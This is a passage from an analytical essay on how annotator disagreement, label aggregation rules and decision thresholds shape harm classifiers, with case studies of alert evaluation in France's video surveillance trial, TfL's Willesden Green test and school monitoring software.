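Oesterling and colleagues then fitted rules to the DICES raters' labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe when the user was offensive, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. The researchers classed this as a mistake because the task was to judge the reply. Other raters objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers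 attributed these cases to an unclear policy, which didn't specify whether such replies were good enough.

Some raters who seemed to make a mistake by judging the whole conversation may have been following the wording of the questions. Aroyo and colleagues describe several questions as asking whether "the conversation" contained something harmful, although the screen highlighted the final reply. The image annotators in *Just a strange pic* also judged prompts, even though their instructions told them to concentrate on the image. Many of them clearly knew the difference, since they wrote that the prompt was racist but the picture was fine.

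The diagnosis of unclear policy has better support, because the experts also seem to have been inconsistent. In Oesterling and colleagues' examples, the experts labelled deflections and follow-up questions as safe. Yet they labelled a reply unsafe when the chatbot deflected the question about Asian people by asking why the user wanted to know. Two or three conversations prove little, but they suggest that Google's specialists had no settled rule for such replies.

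Oesterling and colleagues compared groups of raters to look for differing values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe and raters with less education labelled safe.

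These examples suggest, but don't establish, that the raters held different values. A rater might object to the tea because they care more about medical caution, or because they read the question on medical advice more literally. The analysis also included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had discarded for poor work, so some apparent differences could be noise. The rules can only add reasons to call something unsafe, so they can't directly represent a rater who thinks that a medical or educational purpose makes a conversation safer.

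Oesterling and colleagues accept that unclear policy and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy can mean choosing between values. For example, whoever adds an exception for bus stops to a loitering rule has to decide whether it covers people who sleep there because they have nowhere else to go.

### How much an annotator's background explains

Much of the interest in annotators' backgrounds goes back to work by Sap and colleagues, which, according to Röttger and colleagues, found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In a 2019 study, Sap's team showed that targeted instructions could reduce racial bias in hate speech labels but not eliminate it. In a study published in 2022, the team also measured annotators' beliefs and found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate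 African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black remarks as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to flag posts by Black users, whom it was meant to protect.

Later studies also found differences between groups, but not always the expected ones. Wang and colleagues found that women rated AI-generated images as more harmful to themselves than men did. To test whether this was because so many of the sexual images showed women, they removed 350 images about sex or gender and repeated the comparison, but the difference hardly changed. In DICES, which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters had the largest share who chose the most popular answer.

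Annotators' traits also have small effects on individual ratings. In the PluriHarms data, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, religion and income did not predict ratings on their own.

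Orlikowski and colleagues made a related objection in 2023. Inferring an individual's views from an average difference between groups is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The researchers found that giving a model annotators' demographic details did not significantly improve its predictions of individual toxicity labels. If demographics don't help predict individual labels, a company that recruits one annotator from each group would be wrong to treat that person's labels as representative of the group.

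Li and colleagues answer that annotators' traits could not have explained much of the variation in their data, because most of it is between prompts. This is fair, since they chose prompts to range from harmless to harmful. They also found that safety models predicted ratings better after adapting to individual annotators, which suggests that people have fairly stable views of harm, even if age or income predicts those views poorly.

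A difference between groups that barely helps predict individual raters' labels can still change the majority labels in a dataset. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call a certain post unsafe. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in labels, and someone who guessed each person's label from their group would be right 55% of the time. But a large panel drawn from group A would usually label the post unsafe by majority vote, while one drawn from group B would usually label it safe.

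This is a good reason to recruit a varied pool of annotators and report who was in it, but not to infer a person's opinion from their group, which Oesterling and colleagues also warn against. The four main annotators for DisaBench all had personal experience of disability, yet their median harm ratings for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. They ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, but each gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability.

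## Turning disagreeing votes into one label and one threshold

Somebody has to choose a rule for combining annotators' answers when they disagree, and the score at which the finished detector acts. Either choice can move a post into or out of the target category, even if the policy stays the same.

### One post, two labels

Suppose a pool of raters contains two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the pool, and 30% of its members flag a certain post as harmful. Group B makes up the other 20%, and 80% of its members flag it. The share of the whole pool that flags the post is

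0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40

so the majority label is "not harmful". If the two groups have equal weight, the share is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

and the label is "harmful", although no rater has changed their mind. If group B has weight w, the share is 0.3 + 0.5w, which passes one half once w exceeds 0.4. Whoever recruits the raters or sets the weights therefore decides the label of this post.

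Weighting the groups equally makes sense if group B consists of the people the post attacks, who may understand it better. But it also gives each member of group B four times the influence of a member of group A, which needs a separate justification.

Most projects can't ask a whole pool of annotators about each post. If three annotators drawn at random from this pool label the post, at least two will flag it about 35% of the time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that two posts containing the same phrase can therefore get opposite labels just because different people labelled them.

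An even number of annotators can also tie. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, a post counted as hate when four annotators split two against two. The opposite rule would have produced a narrower category from the same votes.

### Counting votes or asking an expert

Majority vote is the most common rule. It is easy to apply and explain, and it counts every annotator's vote equally. It also corrects slips when the question has a factual answer, because two careful annotators outvote one careless one. That last advantage largely disappears when the dissenter read the post carefully and has different values.

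*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of this criticism, argues that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Whether it does depends on whom a project hires. In one large toxicity dataset, about three-quarters of the annotators were white, but women outnumbered men in the data used for testing.

The usual alternative is to let an expert settle disputed items. This suits a project that enforces a written policy, since one person who knows the policy can decide consistently. But experts disagree too. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. When a single expert decides, such disagreement goes unseen because nobody else's answer is recorded.

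### What majority vote removes from HateXplain

In the HateXplain dataset, three annotators labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Majority vote discards at least one label on each of those posts, which removes about one label in six before training.

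In the test set, annotators disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), they were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues think that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice, which makes it possible to check for careless reading. In 58% of the pairs who labelled these posts differently, both people highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

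This is good evidence that many of the disagreements were not misreadings. It is less clear that disagreement concentrates at the line between hate and offence, because in most of the disputes at least one annotator thought the post was normal. Annotators disagreed most often about posts with the majority label "offensive", but that is the middle option, so it can be confused with either "normal" or hate.

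Muhumuza and colleagues then trained the language model BERT in three ways. One version learned the majority labels. Another learned soft labels, which record how the votes split, so two votes for hate speech and one for offensive become 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs.

| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
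|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't repair the damage and that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by asking for a rating from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, even on disputed posts. A model that had learned the minority's view would therefore score lower. Averaging the separate outputs also merges the individual views again, as the paper acknowledges. The confidence figures are stronger evidence. The model trained on majority labels made fairly confident predictions on posts that had divided the annotators, so an operator who saw only its scores would not know that these posts were disputed.

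### Keeping the votes apart

Soft labels keep every vote, so a model trained on them can learn that a post is disputed. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition that no longer scores systems against majority labels. Entrants predict either the distribution of labels or each annotator's label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did both. They used a language model to predict each annotator's label from examples in its prompt, then pooled those predictions into soft labels, which were competitive.

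The drawback of soft labels, as Gordon and colleagues argue, is that a platform must eventually remove a post or leave it up. Even a perfectly accurate soft label of 0.40 doesn't determine which to do. It also doesn't show whether the 40% who voted for the label come mostly from one group, or mostly from the people under attack.

Models that predict each annotator's labels separately keep that information. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Most of the model is shared, but each annotator has a separate final layer that learns only from that person's labels. The developer combines the predictions at the end, and can change the rule for combining them without collecting new labels.

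With its predictions combined by majority vote, the model reached an F1 of 59.5%, against 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels. Its precision was higher (59.0% against 49.5%) but its recall was lower (60.0% against 68.8%), so it wrongly flagged fewer posts but missed more hate. That is an improvement only for users who care enough about avoiding wrongful flags. It may be more useful that disagreement among the predicted annotators matched real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty. An operator could use it to choose which posts to send to a person.

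Modelling each annotator separately works poorly when annotators have labelled only a few items each. Belay and colleagues instead group annotators who tend to agree, using only their anonymous ID numbers, and model each group. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, the group models did better than both majority vote and individual models. However, they scored the results against majority labels, which is an odd choice for a method meant to preserve minority views.

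### Naming the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a detector choose whose judgment the detector follows. The user describes who should fill each of twelve jury seats, such as a Black woman or a conservative. The software predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. It then draws 100 juries that fit the user's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median jury's result as the verdict. It also shows how many juries would have decided otherwise.

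Suppose a user gives six seats to group A and six to group B in the example above. If the predictions are right, about 53% of such juries would vote to flag the post and about 25% would tie, so the user would see that the verdict could easily change with different jurors from the same groups.

The researchers trained the system on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A conventional model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Using the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and using their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The race or gender specified for a seat is therefore a rough guide to the opinion of the person in it, so the system models individuals and shows how much they differ within a group.

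Eighteen moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit then composed juries, and 16 of the juries could be analysed. The original annotators were in effect a jury that was 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and on average they reversed 13.6% of the conventional model's decisions. The reversals tended to be on comments that the annotators disagreed about.

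The main argument for jury learning is that it makes a hidden choice visible, so a platform can publish it and users can dispute it. The choice can still be a bad one, and Gordon and colleagues concede that someone could pick racist jurors. They also concede that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform itself should defend. The method requires sensitive personal information about annotators, and its jurors are predictions of how past annotators would rate a comment, so they can't discuss a case or change their minds.

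### Personal filters with a legal floor

A platform could avoid a single label by giving each user a separate filter. In the example, it would hide the post from the 40% who would flag it and show it to everyone else. *Personalization up to a Point* (Moscato, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the same toxicity ratings, treating each annotator as a user. Personal filters matched users' own labels better than a majority model did (average F1 of 0.746 versus 0.690).

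But about 4% of the annotators were so lenient that, on more than half of the items they rated, they accepted something most annotators had called hateful. The researchers ran everyone's filter on 2,563 plainly hateful test sentences, such as a threat to shoot the next Muslim the speaker sees. The majority model caught 94.1%, while the lenient annotators' filters caught 41.8%.

The proposed remedy is a legal floor, a rule that overrides the personal filter when a language model classifies a post as illegal with enough confidence. The model, GPT-4o-mini, applies the European Union's definition of illegal hate speech to each post and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. With the threshold set at 85, the rule changed at least one decision for a third of users on the ordinary comments. The filter then fitted 17% of users better and 16% worse. Across all the thresholds tested, the average fit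 changed by less than 1%.

Someone still has to interpret the law. The definition covers incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, but the paper's opening example of a violation is a statement about all women, whom the definition does not mention. Moscato and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use the same mechanism to weaken enforcement.

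Personal filters are also limited because they protect only the reader, and a post can harm the person it is about. If someone publishes a woman's home address and urges others to visit her, hiding the post from her doesn't make her safer. A legal floor only partly removes this limit.

### Scoring a detector against people

The choice of aggregation rule also affects how accurate a detector appears, because developers usually test detectors against majority labels. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proposed scoring detectors against individual raters instead. Raters are inconsistent, and a detector shouldn't be penalised for their mistakes, so the method estimates each rater's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

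Suppose a rater departs from their primary label with probability p each time. The chance that they give two different answers on two occasions is r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, had released 1.8 million comments with ratings, including about 100,000 repeated ratings by the same person. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. If t is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share is o = t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, and therefore

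t = (o − p) / (1 − 2p)

When six raters out of ten call a comment "toxic", removing the raters' slips raises t, the share of people who consider it toxic, to about 0.65. About 35% of people still disagree. The researchers then built a test set that gives each comment several labels in these proportions, so that a detector gets credit only for the share of people who agree with it.

The table uses ROC AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

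| Detector | Against majority labels | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| A toxicity model from a public competition | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| A perfect copy of the majority label | 1.000 | 0.734 |

The competition model's recall also fell, from 0.827 to 0.499. Scores barely drop on tasks where annotators rarely disagree. A classifier that matched the majority vote on every example still scored 99.7% accuracy at choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses, but only 62.6% at judging whether news articles were credible.

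Some of the fall on toxicity may still be noise. The researchers checked the method on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, and it closed only about a third of the gap between an ordinary test set and people's usual answers. The individual standard is also wrong for some purposes. If a platform enforces a written rule, a low score may mean that many people dislike the rule rather than that the detector misapplies it.

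The competition model is now old, but newer models also predict one person's ratings better from that person's other ratings than from a group's averages. In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues showed GPT-5 one person's harm ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings for 50 others. It was off by 19.5 points out of 100 on average, compared with 25.6 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. The safety classifier WildGuard was off by 40.3 points when it answered yes or no, slightly worse than random guessing at 38.6. The comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage because a yes-or-no answer can't express a rating such as 60.

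### Deriving the threshold

The operator needs a threshold for acting on the detector's probability. The standard rule, given by Elkan (2001) in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p now be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrongful flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed harm (a false negative), and let correct decisions have zero cost.

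Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. It rises to 0.5 if the two are equally bad, and to 0.8 if a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a missed harm.

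At a threshold of 0.2, a detector that scores the example post at 0.40 would flag it, even though most of the pool called it harmless. But 0.40 is the share of raters who object, which isn't obviously the probability that anything is true. If a bag has a 40% chance of containing a weapon, someone can open it and find out. There may be nothing further to discover when 40% of people find a joke harmful, and the formula then treats one side's values as a possible error.

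The scores also have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. A model that is overconfident on disputed posts, like the one trained on HateXplain's majority labels, will score posts above a threshold when it shouldn't.

Many operators can also send an item to a human reviewer. If a review carries a loss of R and the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected loss when p lies between R / C_FN and 1 − R / C_FP. With losses of 4 for a missed harm (C_FN), 1 for a wrongful flag (C_FP) and 0.4 for a review (R), the software should ignore items with p below 0.1, flag those above 0.6 and send the rest to a reviewer.

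### Who sets the costs

Often nobody sets the threshold deliberately. In scikit-learn, a programming library, the default threshold for a yes-or-no classifier is a probability of 0.5, which is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is probably not the best choice. In its loan example, mistaking a bad borrower for a good one is five times as costly as the reverse. Expected cost is then lowest if the lender refuses anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad borrower.

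When someone does choose a threshold, that person usually builds, sells or operates the detector. Meta sets the thresholds for its own classifiers, Axis lets installers set its time limits, and Qwen3Guard's operators pick strict or loose mode. These choices reflect a view of how bad each kind of error is, but few of the people who make them write down how much worse they consider one kind than the other.

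If the scores are calibrated, an outsider can work out the ratio from the threshold, because a threshold of t implies that C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t. A platform that removes posts only above 0.9 is acting as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a missed harm. Moscato and colleagues write that missing an illegal post is worse than flagging a legal one, which implies a threshold below 0.5. Yet the confidence levels they report run from 70 to 100. Read as a probability, a level of 85 implies that a wrongful override is almost six times as bad as a miss. This ratio is uncertain because a language model's stated confidence may not be a real probability. Still, the example shows that a threshold can conflict with its designers' stated priorities.

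The person who sets the threshold may not be harmed by either kind of error. A wrongful flag harms the passer-by whom a guard questions or the user whose post disappears, and a missed detection harms the victim. *How do you feel?* (2023) describes a way to ask users instead. Its survey shows people the decisions of a fictional platform, including hateful posts it missed and harmless posts it flagged. Participants choose any number to show how strongly they agree or disagree with each decision. These numbers give the ratios that the formula needs, which an ordinary agreement scale can't provide because it only ranks the answers.

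Somebody then has to combine the answers. Suppose group A, which makes up 80% of the pool, thinks a missed harm and a wrongful flag are equally bad, while group B, the other 20%, thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad. Averaged over the whole pool, the ratio is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, and the threshold is 0.28. If the groups have equal weight, the ratio is 5 and the threshold is 0.17. A post that scores 0.2 is therefore flagged only if the groups have equal weight.

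## Judging whether an alert was correct once the system is in use

Once a detector is running, nobody has labels to compare its alerts with, so staff decide whether each alert was correct. Their standard may differ from the annotators'. A guard, for example, is more likely to ask whether an alert was worth acting on than whether the clip shows an abandoned bag, which is what an annotator asks.

In France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance, software looked for the eight kinds of event listed in a government decree. The trial left a detailed public record of whether alerts were judged correct. The four participants were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) count 47 deployments at about 30 events, using around 800 cameras, in *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, a report to the French Senate.

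### Two kinds of false positive

The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), distinguishes technical from operational false positives. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag. An operational false positive matches the settings but is of no use to staff, such as an alert about a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks. Some cases are hard to classify. If a suitcase's owner is standing beside it but just outside the picture, the suitcase isn't abandoned, but the committee thought one could still say the detection had worked, since a person should check.

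Each operator wrote its own criteria for scoring alerts. SNCF sorted abandoned objects by whether anyone could see what was inside them. It treated buckets, brooms and posts as irrelevant, and suitcases, opaque bin bags and gas cylinders as potentially relevant. During the Olympics it logged 270 alerts for abandoned objects and judged 168 of them false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and reflections, puddles or lighting caused 35. Of the 102 technically correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment and the other 21 were relevant.

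SNCF's precision was 38% (102 of 270 alerts) if a correct alert is one that found an unattended object, and 8% (21 of 270) if it is one worth checking. A mop bucket left in a corridor is an abandoned object in the ordinary sense of the decree's words, but SNCF in effect narrowed the event to objects that might hide something dangerous.

RATP's Olympic figures show an even wider gap.

| Operator and event | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant |
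|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (8%) |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1%) |
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The last column measures different things in different rows. RATP's 14 relevant alerts match the number that staff passed to its command post, so "relevant" there seems to have meant "passed on". RATP attributed the low number to the many security teams already in its stations. On an ordinary night with fewer guards, staff might have passed on more of the same alerts, which would have made RATP's software look more useful.

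The Paris police used another standard at the Paralympics, where they counted 55 of 431 alerts as useful because the control room took some action. The committee, however, credits the software with only one police intervention on the ground. In Cannes, police dealt with 25,639 of the 37,194 alarms during the film festival, and none of those 25,639 required an officer to go to the scene.

### Settings that moved the category

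Staff and vendors also decided in advance what would trigger an alert. In the committee's example of an abandoned suitcase, the software raises an alert when nobody has been beside the suitcase for one minute. A five-minute limit would avoid alerts when travellers leave a suitcase to check a departure board, but it would also delay an alert about a bomb.

Operators often set the crowd density alert to require more than ten people, packed more than five to the square metre. According to the committee, this high threshold is why the Cannes festival produced no density alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movement alerts so high that it had none during the Olympics. Operators chose these strict thresholds to spare staff false alarms. A low false alarm count under such settings is weak evidence that a detector works, because a detector that never raises an alert has no false alarms.

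The interval between alerts also affects the score. A maintenance crew working in a forbidden zone can set off one alert or dozens, depending on how long the software waits before reporting the same event again. RATP chose 30 seconds to avoid missing anything important.

The software could also fail to detect a bag's owner if they were sitting down or wearing a colour close to that of the floor, and it sometimes mistook people who sat or stood still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned items. In SNCF's figures, mistaking a person for an item would count as one technical false positive, the same as an alert about a puddle, although a person can be affected when a guard comes to check.

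### Why intrusion alerts did better

The committee judged the software's technical performance broadly satisfactory for intrusion, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. Over the whole trial, 660 of SNCF's 893 intrusion alerts (74%) were technically correct. One alert led staff to a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, whom police later arrested. RATP halved the time its teams took to respond to an alert.

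The committee considered the software most useful where there were too few people to watch an area but enough to respond. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a large Olympic site, cameras covered an uninhabited island with no permanent patrols, and officers on bicycles could get there quickly. The committee also argued that the software was more useful than the small number of interventions suggests, because checking a doubtful situation can help prevent an incident.

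Hardly anyone has a reason to be in a railway tunnel, so a person whom an intrusion detector finds there is probably an intruder or a member of staff. Most other behaviour that clients want to detect is far rarer among the people on camera, so almost every alert can be false even if the software is accurate.

Suppose a million people pass a camera and ten of them are involved in real incidents. The detector catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

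| | Real incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 1,000 |
| No alert | 1 | about 998,990 |

Precision is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. In general,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (the share of people involved in an incident), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Here b is 0.00001, d is 0.9 and f is 0.001. A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99.9% accurate. Perfect detection would add just one true alert, and to make half of the alerts correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about nine in a million.

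If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, checking the false ones takes more than eight hours. By the threshold formula, acting on an average alert makes sense only if missing an incident is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true when acting means glancing at a screen to see whether someone is on a live track, but it is much harder to defend when acting means that a guard stops and questions the person.

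The base rate also depends on who defines the incident. When anyone in a forbidden zone counted as an intrusion, 79% of RATP's intrusion alerts were correct. Such intrusions were common, partly because RATP's own staff work in those zones. Staff thought few intrusions were worth passing on, so precision was below 1% when only those counted.

### What the evaluators and parliament concluded

On civil liberties, the Comité d'évaluation found no breach of the constitution, European law or the French rules, but it criticised the Paris police for publishing one authorisation five days late, which made it harder to challenge in court. It identified no discriminatory use but thought the risk was real. An operator could draw detection zones over a single stadium stand to watch a younger or poorer crowd, or misuse the abandoned-object alert to target homeless people. France's Défenseure des droits,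 an independent official who protects citizens' rights, warned that software might also treat disabled people's equipment as unauthorised objects. She thought the short list of permitted events reduced the danger.

The finding on discrimination is weaker than it sounds, because the committee's statistical summary sorts alerts by operator and event and so can't show whether the software wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Some of the users, who had scored their own alerts, also helped approve the interpretation of the scores. Senior figures from the police, SNCF and RATP sat on the committee, in a separate group from the independent members, and both groups approved the findings on technical performance.

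Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial with a clearer evaluation. All four users wanted to continue. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee also thought the evaluations were inconclusive, because lack of time had affected the choice of software and its settings.

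Parliament has since extended the trial to 2030. A longer trial is a reasonable response to thin evidence if someone collects the missing evidence, but in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

### Raised arms at Willesden Green

TfL faced a different difficulty when it tested video alerts at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, because some of the events it was looking for never happened. To train the software, staff spent many days at the station acting out the behaviour they wanted it to detect. A police firearms officer posed with a machete and a handgun outside operating hours. The examples therefore showed what TfL's staff and the police expected an incident to look like.

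TfL used raised arms as a substitute for aggression. This trigger produced 66 alerts, some of which may have come from simulations, and nobody reported any workplace violence during the trial. As far as the records show, none of the alerts revealed an attack on staff, and nobody could tell whether the software would have caught one. According to PoliticsHome's *Test tube*, the trigger sometimes gave false positives, and there were no real weapon incidents to check the weapon detector against either.

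The proxy also meant that an alert could point to the victim rather than the aggressor the software was supposed to find. TfL chose raised arms because they often accompany aggression, but it also presented the gesture as a way for threatened staff to call for help without a radio. PoliticsHome gives the example of someone raising their hands in surrender.

TfL's supervisors marked some alerts "valid (no action required)", which is roughly what the French committee calls an operational false positive. One platform gate produced an alert whenever a driver walked through it after emptying a terminating train. The detections were accurate but so frequent that TfL stopped monitoring the gate.

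Many alerts were never judged by a person. The trial generated over 44,000, and the system acknowledged 25,000 of them automatically, mainly because fare evasion sometimes produced more than 300 alerts a day. Supervisors received about 19,000 and acknowledged over 60% of them, but only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, some of which were meant to help prevent suicides. Using the system was voluntary, and some supervisors responded hours or days late. Acknowledging an alert only required clicking on it, so these percentages don't measure how many alerts were correct.

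The alert for a person on the floor also picked up rough sleepers and beggars at the station entrances. TfL presented these detections as a chance to offer help. In France, an alert triggered by a homeless person could be counted as a mistake because the software had reported the person as an object. Neither count shows whether the person wanted attention.

### When a school or a vendor decides

School monitoring software, which scans what students write on school accounts and devices, raises the same question about text. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Over ten months, the company Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. By their standard, precision was a little over a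 third.

Some of these non-issues resemble SNCF's buckets. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". That alert was correct only if the target was the phrase rather than a student in distress. The software also flagged a photography class's pictures as containing nudity, and they then disappeared automatically from the students' accounts. Students could show that this was a false alarm only because some of them had kept copies. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

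The official response to an alert is a poor guide to whether the alert was correct. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan wrote an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle's software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. An evaluation that scored alerts by their consequences would count this one as a success. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before the police need to be involved. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". Tennessee law, however, requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, whatever the vendor intends its alerts to be used for.

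In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state mental health law, or about one for every seven alerts. This ratio measures how often officials thought a child was at risk, but not how often they were right. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

Lawrence officials defend the software by saying that it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member argued that the district had to consider the greater good. Lightspeed Systems, which sells a competing product, says its software helps understaffed schools act early instead of punishing students. If the Lawrence officials are right, reading several hundred false alerts may be worth the adults' time. But precision doesn't measure the burden on students. In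 August 2025 a group of them sued the district, alleging searches of all students' expression "without any suspicion" of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The district declined to comment on the case.

Outsiders can calculate a false alert rate for Lawrence only because the district kept records and released them after a public records request. Lurye points out that elsewhere, technology companies hold these rates and don't publish them. Some vendors also judge the alerts themselves. According to KCUR (2025), ZeroEyes, which looks for guns in security footage, sends each detection to one of its own employees, who decides whether the gun is real before alerting police and staff. This should spare schools many false alarms, but a school that sees only the alerts ZeroEyes passes on can't tell how many real guns the employee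 dismissed.

### What an auditor should ask for

Precision can be calculated from the alerts alone, so it doesn't account for events the detector missed. SNCF designed a measure of recall for the French trial but never used it, because it lacked the time to stage events or match alerts against real incidents. It did search its incident reports for events the software should have caught, and found none. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked the cameras set to detect density and found that none had a suitable view, so the software hadn't malfunctioned, although a passenger in the crowd would have called it a miss.

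Watching a sample of footage reveals missed incidents if they are common. TfL's team watched several hours of recordings, noted the fare evasion that the software had missed and retrained it on those cases, after which alerts rose sharply. This method is impractical for rare events. In the example of a million passers-by, an auditor would have to check footage of almost a million people without alerts to find the one missed incident.

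Staged events are more practical, and the Comité d'évaluation asked for them. An auditor needs a fair number of them, because a detector that catches all of n independent staged events could still have a miss rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 is therefore compatible with missing one event in ten. The people who acted out the training examples shouldn't stage the test, because the detector has already learned how they fall over or abandon a bag.

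An auditor should also find out who labelled the outcomes, whom they work for, and which written criteria and settings applied at the time. The French decree helps by requiring operators to keep a register of what happened after each alert. Two people who don't work for the vendor or the operator could then judge a sample independently, and their kappa would show how far "relevant" depends on the judge. They should see clips with and without alerts, in random order and without knowing which is which. Similarly, SNCF preferred not to have the software mark the suspicious part of the picture, because it wanted staff to analyse the image without being influenced. The published results should give separate counts for alerts that were technically correct, relevant, acted on and never answered.

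Finally, the auditor needs false alarm rates for different groups of people, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose that 100,000 passengers and 100 rough sleepers use a station, and the software wrongly flags 50 of the passengers and 20 of the rough sleepers. The overall false alarm rate is only 0.07%, but it is 0.05% for passengers and 20% for rough sleepers. A rough sleeper is therefore 400 times as likely as a passenger to be wrongly flagged.

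The French software could not have produced such a breakdown, because the rules barred it from using biometric data and it stored only the time, camera and type of event for each alert. Someone would have to code a sample of the images by hand, as Norris and Armstrong's observers did in British control rooms. They would have to arrange this in advance, because RATP kept its recordings for only 24 hours.

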